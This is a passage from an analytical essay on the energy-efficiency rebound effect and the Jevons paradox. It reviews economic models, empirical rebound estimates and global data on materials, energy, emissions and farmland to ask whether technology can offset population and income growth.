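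Energy is also only part of what a service costs. In a field trial, 98 households received new washing machines that used 48 per cent less energy per wash, but they washed only 5.6 per cent more clothes by weight. Even if each extra kilogram had taken its full share of energy, the rebound would have been about 6 per cent. People's time made up 80 to 90 per cent of the total cost of laundry, so the saving on electricity hardly mattered to them. As wages rise faster than energy prices, the same should become true of more services.

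Nearly all this evidence comes from people who already have warm homes and cars. Someone in a cold house with one lamp wants much more heat and light, and can buy more as soon as they become cheaper. *The Rebound Effect* (Sorrell, 2007), an assessment for the UK Energy Research Centre, reports that the few studies of poor countries find larger rebounds, sometimes above 100 per cent. This matters because most growth in population and resource use will happen in these countries.

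### How savings spread through the economy

Sorrell groups several effects of energy efficiency as the indirect rebound. A driver who saves money on petrol will spend it on something else, such as a flight. Making insulation or a new engine also takes energy. Firms that save energy can cut their prices and sell more, and greater productivity raises incomes generally. If many people buy less fuel, its price falls and others buy more. Goods that take a lot of energy to make become relatively cheaper, so customers shift towards them. The economy-wide rebound is the sum of the direct and indirect rebounds.

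Respending the money saved through efficiency usually cancels only a small part of the energy saving on its own. If energy accounts for about a tenth of the cost of everything an economy produces, a household that saves 100 dollars on its gas bill and spends it on average goods indirectly buys about 10 dollars' worth of energy, cancelling roughly a tenth of the saving. The share is larger if the household buys flights.

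Estimates that combine direct rebound with respending can still be large. Stern cites a study that used British households' purchases, and the greenhouse gases released in making them, to estimate a rebound of 41 per cent for gas, 48 per cent for electricity and 78 per cent for vehicle fuel. The last figure is probably high partly because much of the price of petrol is tax. A pound saved on petrol therefore represents less fuel than a pound saved on gas, but spending either pound on the same goods causes the same pollution.

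Indirect effects can also increase the energy saved. Producing and delivering energy takes a lot of energy, so when households buy less of it, suppliers use less too. If energy companies respond to lower sales by investing less, supply eventually shrinks and prices recover, which limits the rebound.

### The Khazzoom–Brookes postulate

In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Len Brookes revived Jevons's concern. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes postulate and neoclassical growth*, formalized it as the claim that, at a constant real energy price, efficiency gains raise energy use above what it would have been without them. Sorrell thinks "Jevons–Brookes" is a better name, because Khazzoom wrote only about the direct rebound.

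Saunders showed that a standard model of economic growth allows this outcome. In the model, output depends on capital (K), labour (L) and energy (E):

Y = f(K, A_L·L, A_E·E)

A_L and A_E measure how efficiently the economy uses labour and energy. When A_E rises by 1 per cent, each unit of energy does 1 per cent more work, so a unit of useful energy costs about 1 per cent less.

Producers first use more useful energy in place of labour and capital. How much more depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily energy can replace the other two. If output stayed the same, the rebound would equal σ.

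Output does not stay the same, because cheaper useful energy makes the economy more productive. If S_E is energy's share of total costs, this adds σS_E/(1 − S_E). The total, with the amount of capital fixed, is

R = σ + σS_E/(1 − S_E) = σ/(1 − S_E).

Energy use therefore backfires if σ is greater than 1 − S_E. If energy makes up a tenth of costs, the threshold is 0.9.

In the long run firms also add capital, which raises output and energy use further. If labour makes up 60 per cent of costs, capital 30 per cent and energy 10 per cent, the added capital increases the rebound by about 6 percentage points and lowers the threshold to about 0.85.

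| Elasticity of substitution | Rebound with capital fixed | Long-run rebound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 37% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 67% | 72% |
| 0.7 | 78% | 83% |
| 1.0 | 111% | 117% |

Economists disagree on the value of σ. Stern cites research that puts it between 0.6 and 1, which spans most of the range from a large rebound to a clear backfire. The economist Derek Lemoine used estimates for separate industries that average only 0.33. With a more detailed model in which prices adjust throughout the economy, Lemoine found a rebound of 38 per cent, close to the simple formula's result. Efficiency gains in the energy industry gave a rebound of 80 per cent, because they make energy cheaper for everyone, while gains in other industries gave 28 per cent.

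Saunders's result therefore shows that backfire is possible and identifies the number on which it depends. It assumes a fixed energy price, so it applies best to a fuel or metal whose producers can easily supply more at the same cost. If extra demand raises the price, people use less and the rebound shrinks. The result also weakens the case for technological optimism, because an economy that can easily replace a resource with capital and labour can cope well with scarcity but is also more likely to see efficiency gains backfire.

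Similar doubts apply to clean energy. In growth models of this type that separate fossil from green energy, progress in green energy can raise the use of both if substitution is easy enough. Cheap solar power can then increase coal use by making the whole economy larger, unless a tax or cap limits coal use.

### Technology, population and income

Huesemann and Huesemann (2008), in *Will Progress in Science and Technology Avert or Accelerate Global Collapse?*, make a broader objection to relying on technology. They rewrite the IPAT identity as

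I = P(T) × A(T) × T,

so that population and affluence both depend on technology. They argue that toolmaking, farming and industry each set off a population explosion, and that modern transport and communications have turned much of the world into consumers of energy and materials. Resource use per unit of output fell at the same time, but in their view it fell too slowly to keep up.

Jevons had similarly expected more efficient use of coal to increase Britain's population and trade as well as its coal use, and so to deplete its coal sooner.

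The claim that technology raises population fits most of history, as does Kremer's model. Technology no longer reliably has this effect because births now fall as people get richer, though medicine still lowers death rates in poor countries.

The argument from rising affluence is stronger, but it applies much more to technology as a whole than to resource efficiency. With the middle values in Saunders's model, a 1 per cent gain in energy efficiency makes the economy only about 0.13 per cent larger, so a tighter standard for fridges does little to raise incomes. Most income growth comes from inventions that raise the output of each worker, and Saunders showed that these increase energy use as well. A society that relies on invention in general to reduce resource use also has to account for the extra consumption that invention makes possible.

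Sorrell draws a similar distinction among energy technologies. Steam engines and electric motors changed how whole industries worked, and he thinks improvements to them probably raised total energy use. Loft insulation only saves heat, so it is much less likely to have that effect.

Huesemann and Huesemann want governments to tax pollution, stop population growth by improving access to birth control, and move rich societies towards stable, lower consumption. They accept that technology is necessary. Their argument gives a reason to add other policies, but does not show how much each would contribute.

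### Estimates for whole economies

Economists can't observe the same economy both with and without an efficiency gain, so they have to estimate what would have happened. According to Stern, Sorrell (2009) concluded in *Jevons' Paradox revisited* that the arguments for backfire were largely anecdotal or relied on restrictive models, but that economy-wide rebounds were probably larger than people usually assumed.

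Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, collected 33 sets of estimates. Twenty-one came from general-equilibrium models, which simulate how prices, wages and output adjust across all of a country's industries. Researchers raise energy efficiency in one part of the modelled economy, run the model again and compare total energy use. The average rebound across these 21 studies was 58 per cent, and 13 of them gave about 50 per cent or more.

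The results depend heavily on assumptions. When researchers varied these, the estimates across the whole collection ran from near zero to more than 200 per cent. Even in the same kind of model, an efficiency gain in industry gave a rebound of about 30 per cent for the United Kingdom and over 130 per cent for Scotland. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to the rest of Britain, and it sells more when its power gets cheaper. Some of the extra production replaces electricity that English power stations would have made, so a backfire in Scotland need not be one for Britain.

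Twelve other estimates, from a variety of methods, averaged 71 per cent. Brockway and colleagues write that ten of them reach about half or more, but their table shows three clearly below that, at 38 per cent, 40 per cent, and 30 to 40 per cent. The average includes the short-run rebound of 90 per cent from a study of 55 countries. Using that study's long-run rebound of −36 per cent instead lowers the average to about 60 per cent. Stern finds the reversal between the short and long run surprising and attributes it to the form of the study's equation, which multiplies any short-run saving by 13 to get the long-run saving.

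Brockway and colleagues give particular weight to an estimate of about 50 per cent rebound from a model of the world economy, because the model was used to test energy-saving policies that governments were considering. They conclude that rebound may remove more than half of the expected savings. So many of the models they reviewed share the same assumptions that the results are better evidence of a large rebound than of any exact number.

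Two estimates put the rebound at almost exactly 100 per cent. For one of them, Sebastian Rausch and Hagen Schwerin fitted a growth model to American data from 1960 to 2011, compared history with a simulation in which energy and equipment prices stayed constant, and found a rebound of 102 per cent. In their model, efficiency improves when energy becomes more expensive or equipment becomes cheaper. Over that period, cheaper equipment raised energy use by more than higher energy prices reduced it.

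Stern, Stephan Bruns and Alessio Moneta used much less theory. They took monthly American figures for energy use, output and energy prices from 1992 to 2016, and estimated how each one responds to past changes in all three. They treated a sudden fall in energy use that neither output nor prices explained as a gain in efficiency. After such a gain, energy use dropped sharply at first and then climbed back, and after about four years the saving was gone.

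Stern acknowledges that an unexplained fall in energy use may not be a gain in efficiency. If people changed their habits for a while, energy use would recover when they changed back, and the method would record a 100 per cent rebound even though no machine had become more efficient. Stern still thinks these two approaches are the best to build on, and suggests a model that combines some of the structure of the first with some of the flexibility of the second.

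*Industrial Energy and Resource Efficiency Rebound Effects* (DESNZ, 2024), a review for Britain's energy department, covers 17 studies of energy efficiency in industry, and their rebound estimates vary widely with the method used. General-equilibrium models gave rebounds of 18 to 134 per cent, while models built from statistical relationships between parts of the economy gave 1 to 25 per cent. Direct statistical analysis, often of individual firms, gave 20 to over 200 per cent. There is much less evidence for materials such as steel and cement. Estimates within single firms and industries are often around 10 per cent, and one economy-wide estimate for car making reaches 77 per cent. Most of what economists know about rebound concerns energy, and it would be rash to assume that it also holds for copper or fresh water.

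### Light and computing

Lighting has the longest record. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson (2006), in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services*, estimated that light in the United Kingdom in 2000 cost less than a three-thousandth of its price in 1800. The average person used about 6,500 times as much light as in 1800 and was about 15 times richer.

How much of that growth the lower price caused depends on how much more light people would have used anyway as they grew richer. If income had no effect on demand for light, a price elasticity of about 1.1 would explain the figures, and more efficient lighting would have slightly increased energy use. If people's use of light rises in proportion to their income, the elasticity is about 0.76, and higher demand would have cancelled about three quarters of the energy saving from each small gain in efficiency. Part of the fall in price came from cheaper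 fuel rather than better lamps.

Stern cites a different study, which found that people spent a constant share of national income on lighting over three centuries. If demand rises in step with income, this implies a price elasticity of exactly 1 and a direct rebound of 100 per cent. The British figures suggest that the share fell, because spending on light per person only about doubled while income rose fifteenfold. Fouquet and Pearson later estimated that the price elasticity reached about 1.7 in the late nineteenth century and declined during the twentieth. These estimates suggest that more efficient lamps increased energy use when most homes were dark, and that this effect weakened as people came to have nearly all the light they wanted.

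Computing efficiency has improved even faster. Fix calculates that the first modern computer, built in 1946, could barely do one computation with a watt-hour of electricity, while a laptop from 2009 could do about a trillion. Yet computers use far more electricity in total than they did in 1946. Fix makes the same argument about the data centres that run artificial intelligence chatbots, but doesn't measure their energy use. A measurement would need both the energy used per answer and the number of answers. If energy per answer falls to a tenth and people ask for twenty times as many, electricity use doubles. Some of the extra questions would have come without the efficiency gain, as people discovered the new service, so they are not rebound.

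Bitcoin is the most striking of Fix's examples. Between 2010 and 2024 the computers that process bitcoin transactions became about a million times more efficient, and their electricity use also rose about a millionfold. Fix presents this as backfire, but over the same years the price of a bitcoin rose from well under a dollar to tens of thousands of dollars. The system issues new coins at a set rate however much computing its operators do, so their income depends mainly on the coin's price, and they buy more electricity when that income rises. If their machines had never improved, competition would probably have led them to spend about as much on electricity and do far less computing with it. This suggests a rebound of about 100 per cent, with any growth in electricity use beyond that due to the price.

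### Objections to the case for backfire

The bitcoin example shows the common mistake of assuming that because efficiency and energy use rise together, one caused the other. Fix reports that American machines turned about 4 per cent of the energy they consumed into useful work in 1900 and nearly 12 per cent in 2000, while energy use per person roughly tripled. Each American therefore got about nine times as much useful work. Fix takes this as backfire, but the same figures are consistent with a large energy saving. If Americans would have wanted nine times as much work even with the machines of 1900, they would have used nine times as much energy each, and better machines saved two-thirds of it. If they would have used no more energy than in 1900, the whole increase was backfire.

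Comparisons between countries raise the same difficulty. Arthur van Benthem found that poor countries today use as much energy per dollar of output as rich countries did at the same income, although they can buy much more efficient products. Rising demand seems to have cancelled the whole saving, but Rob Hart, another economist Stern discusses, points out that people buy more energy-hungry goods as they get richer, whatever happens to efficiency. When he fitted a model that included this effect to data from rich countries, the rebound was 50 per cent, and rising income explained the rest of the lost saving.

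Some critics go much further. *Are There Rebound Effects from Energy Efficiency?* describes economy-wide rebounds as "trivially small". In *Nature* in 2013, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues argued that the economy-wide effect was at most 60 per cent and that talk of backfire was a distraction. *Bouncebackability*, an article by the British energy and climate group ECIU, quotes a literature review by researchers at Yale and elsewhere that found the continued focus on backfire "largely unwarranted". Estimates near 100 per cent make the "trivially small" claim hard to defend, but the other two views are compatible with losing about half of the expected savings.

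The critics' best point is that most general-equilibrium studies assume efficiency improves for free, when in practice people often pay for it. Suppose a family borrows to insulate its house, and the repayments equal the saving on its heating bill. The family may keep the house a little warmer, but it has no extra money for a holiday. Don Fullerton and Chi Ta modelled a tighter efficiency standard that forces consumers to buy more expensive products. With plausible numbers, energy use fell by more than the standard required, because people had less to spend on everything else.

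The rebound also seems to depend partly on what prompts the improvement. Inventions that firms adopt to save money free up cash for other spending, so they should have large rebounds, while costly standards should have small ones. Jevons wrote about such inventions, but much of today's energy policy concerns standards. According to Fullerton and Ta, where a standard already forces people to buy efficient products, an invention that makes those products cheaper saves no extra energy, and the money people save can raise energy use.

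### What rebound does to the exchange between people and technology

A rebound in demand makes population growth harder to offset. In the earlier example, population grows by 1 per cent a year and income per person by 2 per cent, so resource use would grow by about 3 per cent a year without efficiency gains. If higher demand cancels a share R of each saving, efficiency must rise by about 3/(1 − R) per cent a year to keep total use flat.

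| Rebound | Efficiency gain needed each year, population growing 1% | Efficiency gain needed each year, population constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 30% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 15.0% | 10.0% |

With no rebound, it takes one point of efficiency improvement to offset one point of population growth. It takes two points with a rebound of 50 per cent and five with a rebound of 80 per cent. At 100 per cent, no efficiency gain can hold resource use down. Population control has a rebound too, as Alcott argued. But income growth adds more to resource use than population growth in every case, so a large rebound strengthens the case for limiting consumption even more than the case for limiting population.

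These figures apply to improvements in machines and processes, not to the past decline in resource use per unit of output, which already reflects how people responded to cheaper services. Subtracting a rebound from that decline therefore counts most of the effect twice. The error to watch for in forecasts is the opposite one, adding up the savings that engineers think possible and assuming that people will keep them all. Brockway and colleagues found that the models behind many climate scenarios include only some of the ways in which rebound occurs. In 9 of the 15 scenarios they examined, energy use per unit of output falls by more than 2.4 per cent a year in the 2020s, twice the average rate since 1971.

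Governments can also prevent much of the rebound. It arises because efficiency makes a service cheaper, so a tax that raises the price of energy as fast as efficiency improves keeps the cost of the service the same. If efficiency improves by 2 per cent a year, the price of energy has to rise at the same rate, or about 80 per cent over 30 years, and faster still to offset income growth. A cap on total use has a similar effect. Technology then substitutes for population control only with the help of a tax or cap, which many people would resist as they would population control.

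Better experiments could settle the direct part of the dispute. Researchers could give efficient equipment to randomly chosen households in poor countries and compare their spending on everything, including travel and new appliances, with that of households that didn't receive it. If they gave the equipment free to some households and charged others full price, the difference between those two groups would show how much of the rebound comes from the money saved.

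The economy-wide rebound is harder to measure because this requires an indicator of efficiency that does not depend on total energy use, such as the energy needed to make a tonne of steel or move a passenger one kilometre. Researchers would have to collect such indicators for many countries and track total energy use, including the energy in imports, for at least a decade after the improvements. If countries that improved quickly for reasons unrelated to income used no less energy than the others, the rebound estimates near 100 per cent would be right. If they kept about half of the expected savings, efficiency could still offset growth, but it would have to improve about twice as fast as the simple sum suggests.

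## What the record of resource use shows

To estimate rebound, economists have to imagine an economy in which efficiency never improved. Totals are simpler to work out, by adding up how much coal, gravel or grain the world used each year. If technology can substitute for population control, some totals should have levelled off or fallen while people became more numerous and richer. A rising total is weaker evidence against substitution than it looks, because for most resources no government was trying to hold the world total down. The record mostly shows the effects of technology without government targets, though it includes a few cases in which governments set one.

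### Materials since 1970

The International Resource Panel, which advises the United Nations on resource use, calculates that the world extracted 30.9 billion tonnes of materials in 1970 and 95.1 billion in 2020. It used a model to estimate 106.6 billion for 2024, because most of its data end in 2022. These totals cover everything people harvest, fell, mine or quarry.

Between 1970 and 2024, global material extraction grew by a factor of nearly 3.5. Population grew by a factor of 2.2, from 3.7 to 8.1 billion, and extraction per person grew by a factor of 1.6, from 8.4 to 13.2 tonnes. On a logarithmic scale, population accounts for 63 per cent of the growth in extraction and extraction per person for 37 per cent.

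Extraction has grown unevenly. It grew by 2.1 per cent a year until 2000, then by 3.5 per cent a year until 2012, as China and other middle-income countries built cities, roads and power stations. Growth slowed to about 1 per cent a year until 2020, but the panel estimates that it has since risen to 2.9 per cent, so the slowdown does not appear to have been the start of a levelling off.

The total also combines very different materials.

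| Material | 1970, billion tonnes | 2020, billion tonnes | Total multiplied by | Use per person multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomass (crops, grazing, wood, fish) | 12.6 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fossil fuels | 6.1 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Metal ores | 2.7 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Sand, gravel, clay and other minerals | 9.6 | 45.3 | 4.7 | 2.2 |

World output grew by about 3 per cent a year over these 50 years, reaching 4.4 times its starting level. Use of biomass, fuels and metal ores grew more slowly than output, which is known as relative decoupling. Use of sand, gravel and clay grew faster than output and so did not decouple.

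Biomass use per person fell slightly while average income doubled, so population growth accounts for the whole rise in total biomass use. This fits Ehrlich and Holdren's argument. The use of construction minerals fits Wiedmann and colleagues' argument better, because richer people use more concrete for their homes and workplaces.

Sand, gravel and clay make up more than half of the increase in the total. The world is not about to run out of them, but digging them up damages rivers and coasts, and turning limestone into cement releases carbon dioxide. A tonne of gravel counts the same in the total as a tonne of coal or copper ore. The panel warns that such totals combine materials with radically different impacts per tonne, so a rising total does not mean that damage rose at the same rate.

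Much of this material is still in use. In 2019 the world economy took in 105.7 billion tonnes, 9.5 billion of it recycled, and 31 billion tonnes went into buildings, roads, machines and other durable goods. Recycling cannot meet the demand for material while this stock is growing so fast, because most of it will not become scrap for decades. The panel estimates that recycling all the material that is technically recoverable would supply only 30 to 40 per cent of inputs unless production and consumption changed fundamentally.

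Countries need far less new material once they have finished building, which gives some reason for hope, but many have hardly started building. India extracts about 5 tonnes of material per person a year and China about 22. If India's 1.4 billion people reached China's rate, world extraction would rise by about 24 billion tonnes a year, a quarter of the 2020 total.

### Dividing the growth among people, income and technology

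The panel applied the IPAT identity to its own figures. It took population from United Nations data, affluence as output per person, and technology as tonnes extracted per dollar of output. Since the three factors multiply, their logarithms add:

ln(I₂/I₁) = ln(P₂/P₁) + ln(A₂/A₁) + ln(T₂/T₁)

The subscripts mark the start and end of a period. The panel multiplies each term by 100 and prints them as percentages, which can mislead. A net change of 63 means that ln(I₂/I₁) is 0.63, and since e^0.63 is 1.88, extraction rose by 88 per cent.

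| Period | Population | Affluence | Technology | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2000 | +51 | +47 | −35 | +63 |
| 2000–2024 | +27 | +40 | −6 | +61 |
| Whole period | +78 | +87 | −41 | +124 |

Until 2000, technology offset about 36 per cent of the growth in extraction due to population and affluence, but after 2000 it offset only 9 per cent. Population growth slowed in the later period, but extraction grew faster each year because the gain from technology nearly disappeared.

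The panel attributes much of the change after 2000 to growth shifting towards countries that were moving from farming to industry, which takes a great deal of material. Even if every country used less material per dollar, the world's T could still rise if output moved to countries that use more.

Over the whole period, material use per unit of output fell by about 0.8 per cent a year. Holding extraction at its 1970 level would have required a fall of about 3 per cent a year, or 1.6 per cent if population had stayed constant and income per person had grown as it did. Technology therefore improved at about a quarter of the necessary speed, and its improvement would have been only half of what was needed even without population growth.

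These figures also help explain why both sides can cite the same data. Those who blame consumption can point to affluence, the largest of the three terms. But technology offset nearly half of it, so when affluence and technology are combined into use per person, population is the larger term.

World averages hide large regional differences. In Africa between 1970 and 2000, population contributed 80 points of upward pressure on resource extraction and affluence only 6. In Europe, population contributed 15 points and affluence 64, and technology offset 69 per cent of the combined pressure. Extraction fell in only one region, eastern Europe, the Caucasus and central Asia, where the collapse of the Soviet economy contributed more to the decline than better technology did.

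### Energy

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) covers 75 years, in which energy demand rose sixfold and the world economy grew fourteenfold. Population grew about 3.3-fold, so energy use per person rose about 1.8-fold. Energy use per unit of output fell by 57 per cent, or 1.1 per cent a year, while output grew by about 3.6 per cent a year. This fall offset a little under a third of the growth in output, a somewhat larger share than for materials.

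Energy intensity improved faster in 2025 than in the preceding few years, but not fast enough to stop energy demand from rising. The International Energy Agency's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* reports that output grew by 3.1 per cent that year and energy demand by 1.3 per cent, so energy intensity improved by nearly 2 per cent. That was about the average rate for 2010 to 2019, and faster than the 1.3 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024. World population is growing by about 0.8 per cent a year. With the same rise in income per person but no population growth, output would have grown by about 2.3 per cent and energy demand by only about half a per cent.

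China accounts for much of the variation in the global rate of improvement. Its energy intensity improved by nearly 4 per cent a year before 2019, by 0.6 per cent a year from 2019 to 2024, and by more than 3 per cent in 2025. The IEA attributes the slowdown partly to bad weather and partly to a shift towards exports and heavy industry. A large country can thus change the world's apparent rate of technological progress by changing what it makes.

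Some future improvement will come from replacing fuels rather than using them more efficiently. Power stations and engines lose most of the energy in their fuel as heat, and according to the Energy Institute, about two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted this way. Solar panels and wind turbines do not burn fuel, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. As they spread, total energy use can fall with no loss of comfort or travel. But a country can make this switch only once, and afterwards growth in demand raises energy use again.

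### Carbon dioxide and the other greenhouse gases

According to the International Resource Panel, the world emitted about 20 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1970 and 43 billion in 2020, counting a tonne of each gas equally. Population grew by almost the same factor, so emissions per person were about 5.5 tonnes in both years, while income per person roughly doubled. By this calculation, technology offset nearly all of the effect of rising incomes, and population growth accounts for nearly all of the increase in emissions. The pandemic lowered emissions in 2020, so the calculation somewhat overstates technology's effect, but that effect was still much larger for emissions than for materials.

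Growth has since slowed further. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before. Population grew by about 1 per cent a year, so emissions per person are now falling.

Estimates of the growth in carbon emissions over a single year are uncertain. For 2025, the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives a rise of 0.4 per cent, to nearly 38.4 billion tonnes. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.7 per cent, and the Energy Institute gives 1.1 per cent. All three estimates show a rise, but they cover slightly different sources of emissions, and the differences between them are as large as the growth itself.

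The Global Carbon Project projects that carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement will fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range from a fall of 1.5 per cent to a rise of 0.6 per cent, so emissions may not fall at all. Much of the expected fall comes from a 1.9 per cent drop in emissions from oil, which became scarce after the Iran conflict closed the Strait of Hormuz, rather than from better technology. Emissions from coal are still rising slightly. Fires and forest damage in south-east Asia have raised emissions from land, so the projected total for 2026 is a record 43.3 billion tonnes.

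Clean technology has slowed the rise in emissions, though. The IEA estimates that the solar panels, wind turbines, nuclear plants, electric cars and heat pumps installed since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025. Emissions that year were 5 per cent, or about 1.8 billion tonnes, above their 2019 level. Without these technologies the rise would have been about 4.8 billion tonnes, so they prevented a little over 60 per cent of it. Carbon Brief describes a similar result from a study in *Nature Climate Change*, which found that solar, wind and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the emissions that growing energy demand would otherwise cause.

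These estimates leave out any rebound in energy use from cheap solar power, so the true saving may be smaller. They also depend heavily on the baseline. Deng and colleagues estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes in 2025, more than three times the IEA's figure, presumably because they count all clean power stations and not just those built since 2019.

The record is most encouraging for electricity. Lempriere (2026) reports in *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for ‘first time ever’* that, according to the energy think tank Ember, wind and solar met 99 per cent of the growth in electricity demand in 2025 and generation from fossil fuels fell by 0.2 per cent. The economy grew at an ordinary rate that year, so a recession does not explain the fall. But Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* reports that total coal use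 reached a record 166 exajoules, since steelworks, cement kilns and other industries also burn coal.

Emissions would be too high even if they stopped rising. The Global Carbon Project estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide before warming reaches 1.5°C, which is less than four years of emissions at the present rate. If the population stopped growing tomorrow, the world would use up that allowance almost as quickly.

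### Efficiency against consumption in single industries

World totals mix industries that improved quickly with others that hardly changed. In *Can Efficiency Improvements Reduce Resource Consumption?* (2014), Jeffrey Dahmus followed ten activities separately over long periods: making pig iron, aluminium and nitrogen fertiliser; generating electricity from coal, oil and gas; rail freight; air travel; motor travel; and household refrigeration.

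Efficiency improved in all ten activities, in some of them many times over. But over the full period, the quantity of the good or service grew faster than efficiency in every case, so resource use rose considerably.

Dahmus also found a few periods of about ten years in which efficiency improved as fast as quantity grew, or faster. These periods followed government efficiency standards, price rises or upheaval in an industry. The sample is small, but it suggests that technology can hold down resource use when people have a strong incentive to save resources, and that the effect fades when standards stop tightening or prices fall back.

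Dahmus did not estimate how much of the growth in quantity was rebound. Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas tried to include the response of demand in *A simple extension of dematerialization theory* (2017). Suppose technology cuts both the material needed for a service and its cost by k per cent a year. Income per person grows by g per cent, and population by n per cent. With η again as the price elasticity of demand, and θ as the percentage by which demand rises when income grows by 1 per cent, total material use falls only if

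k(1 − η) > θg + n

With k at 4 per cent and η at 0.5, technology alone would cut material use by 2 per cent a year. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and demand rises in step with them, material use stays flat if the population is constant and rises if it grows. Faster progress does not help if η is 1 or more.

Magee and Devezas compared cost and use for 57 materials and products, including metals, plastics, fuels and electronic components, and found that none met the condition for falling use. Even information technology did not meet it, because demand for chips grew so much as they became cheaper. Use of a few materials did fall, but for other reasons. Governments restricted asbestos because it causes cancer, and synthetic fibres took over much of wool's market.

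This is strong evidence against relying on technology alone, as Magee and Devezas concluded, but weaker evidence about total damage. Polyester use grew partly because it replaced cotton and wool, which need much more land. In a study of one material at a time, that growth looks like a failure, and the pasture it saved is left out. In a study of total tonnes, a small change in gravel use can hide a large change in something more important.

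### Whether rich countries use less

If technology ever brings resource use down, it should do so first in rich countries, which have the best equipment and have already built most of their roads and cities. Whether it has done so there depends partly on how one counts imports.

The territorial measure of material use is the weight of what a country extracts and imports, minus the weight of what it exports. An imported car therefore counts as a tonne or two, while its material footprint includes all the ore, coal and rock that went into making it. In 2020, according to the International Resource Panel, high-income countries used 19 tonnes per person on the territorial measure and 24 tonnes by footprint. The middle-income countries that do much of the world's manufacturing, including China and Brazil, used 20 tonnes on the territorial measure and 19 by footprint. They appear to consume more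 than rich countries only when traded goods are counted by their own weight.

The trend in resource use per person is more encouraging than the level. Between 2000 and 2020, use per person in high-income countries fell from 22 to 19 tonnes on the territorial measure and from 27 to 24 tonnes on the footprint measure. Because both measures fell by about the same amount, imports cannot explain the fall. But the population of these countries grew by about an eighth over the same period, so their total footprint hardly changed.

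Rich countries have come about as close as anyone to the result that optimists predict, since their total material use did not rise over 20 years in which their incomes did. But their use per person was still twice the world average when the total levelled off, and it levelled off partly because construction was weak after the 2008 financial crisis. Part of their population growth also came from migration, which does not add consumers to the world, though migrants usually consume more after they arrive.

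The evidence on carbon dioxide is better because researchers have studied it more. Dominik Wiedenhofer, Helmut Haberl and colleagues reviewed 835 articles on decoupling in 2020. They found that relative decoupling was common for materials and emissions, but lasting absolute decoupling was rare. Some industrial countries had recently cut emissions while their economies grew, though the cuts were smaller when the researchers counted emissions from producing imports. Energy use had decoupled from output mainly because machines turned more of each fuel into useful work, while the amount of useful work kept growing with the economy.

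Klaus Hubacek and colleagues (2021) compared territorial emissions with the emissions caused by consumption, including imports, in 116 countries between 2015 and 2018. Territorial emissions fell while the economy grew in 32 countries, and consumption emissions did so in 23. Imports therefore account for some of the apparent successes but not most of them. Four years is short enough that a mild winter or a slump in one industry can produce a temporary fall.

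Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel's *Is green growth happening?* (2023) found that 11 of 36 high-income countries cut their consumption-based emissions between 2013 and 2019 while their economies grew. At the rates they achieved, these countries would need on average more than 220 years to cut emissions by 95 per cent, equivalent to a fall of around 1.4 per cent a year. By then they would have emitted 27 times their fair share of what the world could still emit while keeping warming to 1.5°C.

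The number 27 depends on Vogel and Hickel's choice to define a fair share by dividing the remaining emissions equally among the world's people. A larger share for rich countries would lower it considerably. To arrive at 220 years, they assumed that countries will never cut emissions faster than they did in the 2010s, when solar panels and batteries cost much more than they do now. Even at three times that speed, these countries would need more than 70 years to reach the goal. The study makes a strong case that past rates are too slow, but it does not show that faster rates are impossible.

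### Falling metal use in the United States

Andrew McAfee's *More from Less* (2019) makes the best-known case that rich countries are already using fewer resources. Using government statistics on American minerals, McAfee found that steel use in 2015 was more than 15 per cent below its 2000 peak, and that aluminium and copper use were down about 32 and 40 per cent from their peaks, although the economy and population had grown. He credits competition, which rewards firms for spending less on materials, and technology that lets them do so. He also gives some credit to public concern and government action against pollution.

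Drinks cans are an example of efficiency improving without help from regulation. An early aluminium can weighed 85 grams and a modern one weighs about 13, because manufacturers save money by using less metal.

However, these statistics count imported metal but not the metal inside imported cars, washing machines and tools. In the International Resource Panel's figures for North America, material use of all kinds fell from 32 to 26 tonnes per person between 2000 and 2020 on the territorial measure, and from 36 to 30 by footprint, which includes the materials used to make imported goods. The two falls are nearly equal, which supports McAfee. But fuels and building materials dominate these figures, so the totals are a poor check on copper or steel. The region's population also grew by nearly a fifth, so its total footprint stayed about level.

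McAfee has shown that a rich economy can keep growing for years without using more material. It is still uncertain whether American use of metals has really fallen. Any fall is due to some mixture of lighter products, substitutes such as glass fibre, less need for new buildings, and imports. Meanwhile, world extraction of metal ores more than tripled between 1970 and 2020.

### Farmland and the Green Revolution

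Farming is the strongest case for technology on a world scale, where imports can't distort the result. By the International Resource Panel's figures, the crop harvest grew by 2.2 per cent a year for five decades, roughly tripling. Cropland grew by only 16 per cent, from about 13.4 million square kilometres in 1970 to 15.4 million in 2022. Population more than doubled, so farmers fed each person better from about half as much cropland per person.

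Most of the growth in grain harvests since the 1960s has come from higher yields. In that decade, farmers in Asia and Latin America began growing the new wheat and rice of the Green Revolution with fertiliser and irrigation. These plants were short and sturdy, so they could carry heavy heads of grain without falling over.

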